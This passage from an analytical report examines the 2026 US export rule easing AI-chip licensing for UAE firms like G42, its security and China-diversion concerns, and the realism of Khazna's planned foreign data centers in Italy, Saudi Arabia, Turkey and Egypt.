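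The biggest change came in July, in a BIS rule published in the Federal Register as *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). BIS took the UAE out of the country groups for missile and chemical-weapons concerns and put it in a favored group. That alone would have ended the license requirement for AI chips throughout the UAE, so BIS added a clause that keeps the requirement and exempts only a list of approved recipients. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* points out that some press coverage missed the clause and described the chips as license-free throughout the country.

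| Recipient in the UAE | License needed for advanced AI chips? | End date |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | no | none given |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | no | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | no | none given |
| MGX | yes, but BIS intends to review applications "favorably" | – |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | yes, unless BIS adds them to the list | – |

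The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. A company that wants to join asks BIS for an opinion, and the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide. Even a listed company needs a license if the chips are for a use or user that other parts of the regulations restrict.

Khazna is not on the list of approved companies. BIS extended the American companies' approval to all their subsidiaries, but it named only two of G42's, Core42 and one other cloud unit. This probably makes no difference at Stargate UAE, where Khazna provides the building and other companies own and use the chips. It would matter if Khazna wanted to buy chips and rent out computing power itself.

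G42's deadline is exactly 270 days after the rule took effect. The published rule gives the date as April 6, although *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (Egan, Leiter and colleagues, 2026), by lawyers at Skadden, gives April 10. BIS did not define "become U.S. companies", which could mean moving the headquarters, incorporating in the United States or selling a majority to Americans. Microsoft and Silver Lake already own parts of G42, so having a few American shareholders is evidently not enough. Within days of the rule, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). G42 does not appear to have announced a change of nationality by early December.

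If G42 misses the date, it will have to apply to stay on the list. Chips it already has could presumably stay where they are, since the rule governs shipments and transfers. OpenAI and Oracle would keep their exemptions, and the partners might get around the problem by having one of them own the new chips instead of G42. The 35,000-chip allowance no longer limits what G42 can buy, at least until April. If a hall at Stargate UAE is empty this winter, the cause is more likely to be late deliveries, unfinished construction or a shortage of money than a missing license.

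### Guarding the chips

G42's compliance program, the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE), is a security program for data centers that run export-controlled American chips, according to AI Infra Summit's *Alex Trafton*, a profile of the Core42 executive who led the work. The UAE's ambassador to Washington described physical and cybersecurity rules, regular audits, third-party checks, and oversight by both governments (Al Otaiba (2025), in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership*). The RTE draws on NIST SP 800-53, the US government's standard catalog of security controls.

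When G42 announced the November approval, it described the RTE as approved under Commerce Department guidelines. After the March meeting, the State Department called the RTE "already operational". The State Department's statement is better evidence than G42's, but it does not show how well the controls work.

In February 2026 G42 proposed going further, with cryptographic tracking that would show where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorized. The tracking would be continuous instead of relying on periodic audits, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). The UAE Embassy has since written of the system as if it were already running, though in the spring the State Department had described G42 and its American partners as still "exploring" it.

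The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal describes good practice for a large licensed site. Staff should check each user's identity and affiliations before granting access, and approve people for particular projects instead of the whole system. They should keep records of every chip from purchase to installation, count the hardware periodically, and control the export of trained models as well as machines. An independent monitor should watch continuously and report problems to the licensing authority. G42's actual obligations may differ.

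Those obligations are mostly secret. The full May 2025 agreement, the conditions of the November approvals and the RTE's audit results all seem to be unpublished. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often G42 must report, which customers it must refuse, or what happens after a violation.

The July rule also leaves unclear which conditions still apply. BIS normally enforces site security through the terms of a license, so chips that arrive without one have no such terms. BIS published no security requirements with G42's exemption. The unpublished agreement may still require the RTE for every chip, and G42 has a strong reason to behave well until April. But the American companies' exemptions have no end date, so BIS would have to rely on the general regulations, its power to change the list, and whatever those companies have promised privately.

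### Would the UAE otherwise buy Chinese?

Supporters of the deal see it as a contest over whose technology the Gulf will use. Alvarez & Marsal argue that if American companies hold back, others will supply the computers instead and gain influence by doing so. They note that Huawei's cloud business extended its AI model service to nine more countries, including the UAE, in April 2026. Commerce similarly defended the November approvals as a way to promote "American AI dominance". The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls the approach "Compute Diplomacy".

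The argument depends on China being able to supply a project of this size. According to Lawfare, export controls on chipmaking tools limit how many chips Chinese companies can make and how good those chips are. If so, the UAE has no good alternative for a gigawatt of computing, and Washington could have asked for more. Lawfare suggests making access to chips conditional on limits to Gulf investment in Chinese chip and AI companies. This seems to me more convincing than the fear of losing the sale, at least while Chinese chips remain scarce.

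*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2026) finds it unclear what the United States got for the July exemption. BIS justified it largely by the alliance, citing the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and Emirati investments in the United States worth over $1 trillion. BIS also praised the UAE's export controls, but the timing suggests that the war helped the UAE get the exemption.

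### Could China use the chips anyway?

Epoch AI's median estimate, cited by Alvarez & Marsal, is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power. The estimates range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Stargate UAE is an unlikely source of smuggled chips because its heavy, liquid-cooled racks would be hard to remove unnoticed from a guarded site.

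Remote access is harder to rule out. A Chinese company could rent computing time through a subsidiary or front company without moving a chip. Critics of the July rule fear this, according to *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* (Mattone, 2026). A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would treat such access like a physical export, but it was still pending in July. For now, much depends on how well G42 and the American operators check their customers.

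Al Otaiba replies that the direct involvement of American companies protects the chips from diversion. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, argued that the July rule would strengthen AI security and disputed commentary he considered inaccurate (Combs (2026), in *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). BIS points to the export control officer it keeps in the UAE and its work with the local authorities. These precautions are reasonable, but without published audits outsiders have to take them on trust.

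### Dependence and conflicts of interest

Another objection is that important computing power would sit in a monarchy whose national security adviser also controls G42. In a dispute, the UAE's rulers could threaten the power supply or the operators' access. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models, and the company, unable to identify every user's nationality, shut them off for everyone. The episode shows why each side wants the computers on its own soil. Alvarez & Marsal conclude that computers under an operator's own control are safer from such interruptions. Such control is an advantage for G42, but it would also make the computers harder for Washington to switch off.

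G42's closest response is Xiao's promise to match the campus in the United States. BIS maintains that the exports will not compromise the American buildout. Neither statement addresses what would happen to the Abu Dhabi computers in a crisis. American companies would not depend heavily on the site at its initial 200 MW, but they might at 5 GW.

The conflict-of-interest charge concerns MGX, Khazna's minority shareholder. According to CNBC's *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), MGX paid for its $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance with USD1, a digital token issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. The issuer of such a token typically invests the dollars behind it and keeps the interest. At 4%, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year for as long as the tokens stayed in circulation. The Wall Street Journal reported in early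 2026 that an investment company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun, who chairs both G42 and MGX, had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty for $500 million.

Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called on Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about it. When asked about the Trump family's businesses, the White House usually says that Trump's children manage his assets in a trust and that there is no conflict. G42 does not seem to have replied publicly on this point. No public evidence shows that the crypto deals bought the exemption. The war and the alliance could explain most of it, but they don't explain why BIS promised favorable treatment to MGX by name, in a single sentence and without giving a reason.

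## How much of Khazna's foreign expansion is real so far?

Khazna does not appear to have a data center running outside the UAE. Its most advanced foreign project is in Italy, where Khazna and the energy company Eni want to build a 500 MW campus near Milan. They were still designing the campus when they received EU merger approval in August 2026. In Saudi Arabia, Khazna has bought land, and an executive said in 2025 that construction had started, though the evidence for that is weak. Its other foreign projects are still plans, and at least one has missed its target date.

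### The 2030 target

At the Gitex trade fair in Dubai in October 2025, Khazna announced that it would add more than 1 GW of capacity by 2030, over 400 MW of it abroad. The rest would be in Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ajman, according to Dayanand's *Khazna to add 1 GW data centre capacity across key markets*. That leaves roughly 600 MW for the UAE, so the plan can't include all of Stargate UAE, which is 1 GW, though it might include the first 200 MW. Middle East AI News' *Khazna plans over 1GW capacity expansion by 2030* mentions Stargate alongside the other domestic projects, which suggests that Khazna counts it separately, but the wording is ambiguous.

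In Computer Weekly's *Khazna leads UAE's global AI push with massive datacentre expansion*, Tinboat Arslanouk, who runs Khazna's international business, gave an "ultimate goal" of 5 GW across all the company's markets but set no date for it.

| Country | Partner | Planned IT capacity | Power source | Last reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | Eni | 500 MW, first half of a hoped-for 1 GW | new gas plant with carbon capture | preliminary agreement, EU merger approval, in design (August 2026) |
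| Saudi Arabia | none known | up to 200 MW | not known | land bought, construction unconfirmed (December 2025) |
| Turkey | none known | up to 100 MW | some solar, main source not known | pre-construction (December 2025) |
| Egypt | Benya Group | 25 MW at first | not known | pre-construction (December 2025) |
| France | none known | not known | not known | "actively working" on it (October 2025) |
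| Southeast Asia | none known | not known | not known | exploring (October 2025) |

The four projects with a stated size add up to 825 MW, about twice Khazna's foreign target of 400 MW. Khazna may expect to finish only half of the 825 MW by 2030, or it may count only its own share of the 500 MW Italian campus. Half of that campus plus the 200 MW Saudi project would be 450 MW. MEED's *UAE’s Khazna acquires land for 200MW Dammam data centre* (2025) put all 400 MW in Saudi Arabia, but Khazna's announcement spread the target over several countries.

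Khazna's chief strategy officer, Johan Nilerud, told Dayanand that one megawatt costs around $10 million to build. At that rate, the foreign part of the plan would cost at least $4 billion, well above the $2.62 billion Khazna borrowed in 2025, although partners such as Eni would presumably pay part of it.

### Italy

The Italian project grew out of a deal between governments. In February 2025 the UAE's president visited Italy and promised $40 billion of investment. During the visit G42, Eni and MGX signed a letter of intent for 1 GW of data centers, according to Middle East AI News' *Khazna, Eni partner to create 500MW Milan AI Campus*.

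In July 2025, Khazna and Eni signed heads of terms for a joint venture to build a 500 MW data center campus in Ferrera Erbognone, about 45 km from Milan. Heads of terms are a preliminary agreement on the main points of a deal, made before binding contracts. An Emirati and an Italian minister attended the signing in Rome. Khazna would contribute its experience in designing and running large data centers, and Eni would provide the energy.

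Neither company seems to have published a budget. A rival developer, K2 Strategic, plans a campus of up to 400 MW on the edge of Milan for about €5.3 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Data centres*. At the same cost per megawatt, Ferrera Erbognone would cost about €6.6 billion, which may not include the power plant.

### The gas plant

Eni plans to supply the campus with what it calls "Blue Power", electricity from a new gas plant that captures its carbon dioxide. The plant would use a combined cycle, in which burning gas drives one turbine and the hot exhaust boils water to drive a second with steam. The best combined-cycle plants turn about 60% of the gas's energy into electricity, compared with about 40% for an open-cycle plant like the one planned at Al Dhafra.

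To capture the carbon dioxide, a plant usually cools its exhaust and passes it through a tower, where a liquid solvent absorbs the gas. Heating the solvent releases nearly pure carbon dioxide and lets the solvent be reused. The heat usually comes from steam that could have generated electricity, so the plant burns more fuel for the same output. Eni would send the carbon dioxide to a storage hub at Ravenna, according to il Giornale's *Eni-Khazna, l’energia italiana accende i data center dell’IA* (2026). Ravenna is on the Adriatic coast, about 270 km from the campus.

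At a PUE of 1.18, as assumed earlier for Stargate UAE, the full campus would draw 590 MW, or about 5.2 TWh a year. A modern combined-cycle gas plant emits around 350 kg of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so powering the campus without capture would emit about 1.8 million tonnes a year. Capturing 90%, a common design goal, would leave roughly 180,000 tonnes, plus any methane that leaks before the gas reaches the plant. Hardly any gas power plants capture carbon dioxide on this scale today. If the capture equipment or the route to Ravenna were late, the campus would run on ordinary gas power in the meantime.

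The project also depends on the price of gas. If the plant turned half of the gas's energy into electricity after capture losses, a rise of €10 per megawatt-hour in the gas price would add about €20 to each megawatt-hour of electricity, or about €100 million a year at full load. Eni produces gas itself, so it could offer Khazna a fixed price and take on the risk, but the terms are not public.

### Has the joint venture been completed?

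Khazna and Eni notified the European Commission of their joint venture on July 14, 2026, and the Commission approved it without conditions on August 7, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission approved joint venture by Khazna and Eni without conditions* (2026). The Commission used its simplified procedure because the two companies have a small combined market share, according to Teleborsa's *UE approva joint venture sui data center tra Eni e Khazna* (2026).

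EU law generally forbids companies to complete such a deal before the Commission approves it, so the joint venture can't have closed before August 7. Neither company appears to have announced a closing by early December. They may not have signed a binding contract, since the Commission also accepts notifications from companies that show a good-faith intention to sign one.

The Commission looked only at competition. The gas plant, the campus and any pipeline to Ravenna will also need environmental and building permits from Italian authorities. There seems to be no public record that Eni or Khazna has obtained them.

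Italy's government can speed up a data center program by declaring it to be of strategic national interest and appointing a special commissioner to coordinate the permits. By August 4 it had done this for seven programs worth more than €25 billion, including K2's and an €8 billion plan by the American company Vantage for several sites around Milan. The Eni and Khazna campus was not among them, although Adolfo Urso, the minister who proposed the two newest additions, had attended the signing in Rome. Khazna and Eni may not have applied yet. For now, rivals that will probably seek the same tenants have an advantage.

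A large gas plant usually takes about three years to build once permitted. Even if Eni started in early 2027, the plant would open around 2030, the last year of Khazna's plan. The campus could open earlier on power from the grid, but then it would lose its main selling point. Italy will probably contribute little to the 400 MW by 2030.

### Saudi Arabia

Arslanouk told Computer Weekly in October 2025 that Khazna had "started construction in Saudi Arabia". In spring 2025, EnterpriseAM's *Khazna to build 100 MW data center in Türkiye* had already described the Saudi construction as advancing and reported that Khazna wanted 25% of the country's market.

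In December 2025 Khazna was still announcing the purchase of land. The plot in Dammam, on the Gulf coast, covers 225,000 square meters and has room for up to 200 MW, according to the company's release on Zawya, *Khazna Data Centers names new country head and advances expansion plans*. That is about the same amount of land per megawatt as at QAJ1, Khazna's site in Ajman. The release gives no construction date, and MEED noted that Khazna had not disclosed a schedule.

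Khazna may have bought the land months before it announced the purchase, or Arslanouk may have meant a different site, since EnterpriseAM reported that the company had picked two sites in the kingdom. He may also have been counting early preparation as construction. Khazna is not always careful about such distinctions in its announcements. In the December release, it gave the capacity of its 30 live data centers as "almost 650MW", the same total that its technology chief had given in October for running and unfinished capacity together.

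Large data centers typically take 18 to 24 months to deliver their first capacity, according to MEED, which understood that Khazna's modular design could cut this to 9 to 12 months. If work in Dammam really began in October 2025, the first phase would have been ready by October 2026 on the faster schedule, but Khazna does not appear to have announced that it is. On the typical schedule, it would open between April and October 2027.

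The war may have slowed the project. Dammam is about 50 km from the capital of Bahrain, where Iran struck Amazon's data centers in 2026. Ships reach Dammam's port through the Strait of Hormuz, where MEED reported in November 2026 that shipping was still disrupted. Khazna could bring transformers and generators in through the Red Sea and truck them across Saudi Arabia, but that would cost more.

### Turkey, Egypt and the vaguer plans

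Khazna announced its Turkish data center in spring 2025. It would be in an industrial zone in Ankara and have a capacity of up to 100 MW, according to *Khazna to Establish AI-Ready Facility in Ankara, Expanding Investment Footprint in Türkiye* (2025), a notice from Invest in Türkiye, the government's investment office. The first phase would serve cloud customers, with AI to follow. The plans include solar panels, reuse of wastewater, and backup generators that can run on fuel made from vegetable oil.

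Khazna wanted to appoint a general contractor for its Turkish project by the middle of 2025. In October, Arslanouk spoke only of "exploring opportunities" in Turkey, which is surprisingly tentative for a project with a site and a planned size, and in December the project was still in pre-construction. *Khazna TUR1*, an undated entry in Data Center Map's directory, lists it as planned. It may be on hold, though Khazna doesn't seem to have canceled it.

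In Egypt, Khazna is working with the technology company Benya Group on a data center in Cairo's Maadi Technology Park. Barakat gives its initial capacity as 25 MW and describes it as the country's first hyperscale facility. In spring 2025 Khazna was still deciding where to build a $250 million data center in Egypt, presumably the same one, which was due in 2026. MEED still listed the Egyptian project as pre-construction in December. Khazna's similar-sized AUH8 building in Abu Dhabi was scheduled to take about 16 months from groundbreaking. On that schedule, even if construction in Cairo began in January 2026, the building would open around May 2027 at the earliest, so Khazna will almost certainly miss the 2026 date.

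Arslanouk also mentioned projects in France and opportunities in Southeast Asia, but named no sites, partners or Southeast Asian countries. Neither seems to have made any public progress since.

If Khazna finished everything it has planned in Saudi Arabia, Turkey and Egypt by 2030, it would have 325 MW abroad. It would still need at least 75 MW more from Italy or from a project it has not yet described.

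### What belongs to G42 instead

Some projects credited to Khazna belong to its parent, G42. The best known is a geothermal data center in Kenya with an initial capacity of 100 MW. The summary of Barakat's report names Khazna as EcoCloud's partner on the project, but the body names G42. EnterpriseAM has listed Kenya among Khazna's sites under construction. G42 might well hire Khazna to build there, as it did at Stargate UAE, but there is no clear evidence that it has.

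Core42, G42's cloud company, also has a €1 billion supercomputer project in Italy with the local company iGenius, separate from the Eni campus. According to Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown*, G42 plans data centers in France, Italy and Kazakhstan, and has built four times as much computing capacity in the United States as in the UAE. The French plan may be the one Arslanouk meant. G42 already has a large foreign business, but Khazna, its landlord company, does not yet.

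### Why go abroad?

Everything Khazna runs is in the UAE. Barakat warns that this leaves the company exposed to changes in policy or demand there. She adds that expansion is also risky because Egypt and Kenya differ greatly from the UAE and from each other.

Relations between governments also influence where Khazna expands. The Italian campus came directly out of a state visit, and the Ankara plan followed more than $50 billion of agreements between the UAE and Turkey in 2023. Such deals can help Khazna get land and permits, but they can also lead to announcements before there are customers. No tenant seems to have publicly committed to any of Khazna's foreign sites, which matters a great deal because Khazna is a wholesale landlord.

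Khazna says it is expanding abroad because governments and companies want their data kept at home. "Our proposition is to come to the country and build infrastructure locally," Arslanouk told Computer Weekly. Keeping data in a local building puts it under local law, but if the tenant is an American cloud company, American courts may still be able to demand the data, whoever owns the building. Khazna's reason for expanding into Saudi Arabia is that it thinks local firms lack the capacity that American hyperscalers want there.

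Khazna announced all these plans before the war began in February 2026, so the war can't have been the original reason for them, though it may have made some more attractive. Investors and analysts told Semafor that businesses would store data in more places and that Europe would gain, which favors Khazna's plans in Italy but hardly those in Dammam.

### Jobs and economic benefit

Khazna claims that each new facility contributes more than $320 million to GDP and supports over 1,150 jobs, "from construction to long-term operations". It does not appear to have published its method or the facility size it assumed, and there seems to be no independent estimate for any of its projects.

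Italy's industry ministry expects construction of K2's Milan campus to employ an average of about 2,000 workers over four years, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Data Center*. After that, the ministry expects about 200 permanent jobs at the campus and 1,300 at related businesses.

| Site | Average construction workforce | Permanent jobs on site | Permanent related jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2, 400 MW (ministry estimate) | 2,000 | 200 | 1,300 |
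| 30 MW building at the same rates | 150 | 15 | about 100 |
| 100 MW building at the same rates | 500 | 50 | 325 |
| Ferrera Erbognone, 500 MW, at the same rates | 2,500 | 250 | about 1,600 |

By this measure, a 100 MW building would support about 875 jobs, even counting both temporary and permanent ones, and a 30 MW building only about 260. Small sites need more people per megawatt, which may explain part of the gap. But in February 2026 Khazna's own operations unit had a little over 230 people for more than 30 data centers, or about eight per site. Most of the 1,150 jobs must therefore be in construction or at other companies.

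The GDP figure also looks high for a small building. The 30 MW AUH8 has a budget of $300 million, which is less than the supposed contribution to GDP. GDP counts only value added within the country, so money spent on imported generators and cooling equipment adds nothing. The claim is more plausible for a 100 MW building, or if the figure includes many years of operation and spending by suppliers and workers. The ministry's estimates may also be generous, because the ministry promotes these investments and probably relied on K2's application.
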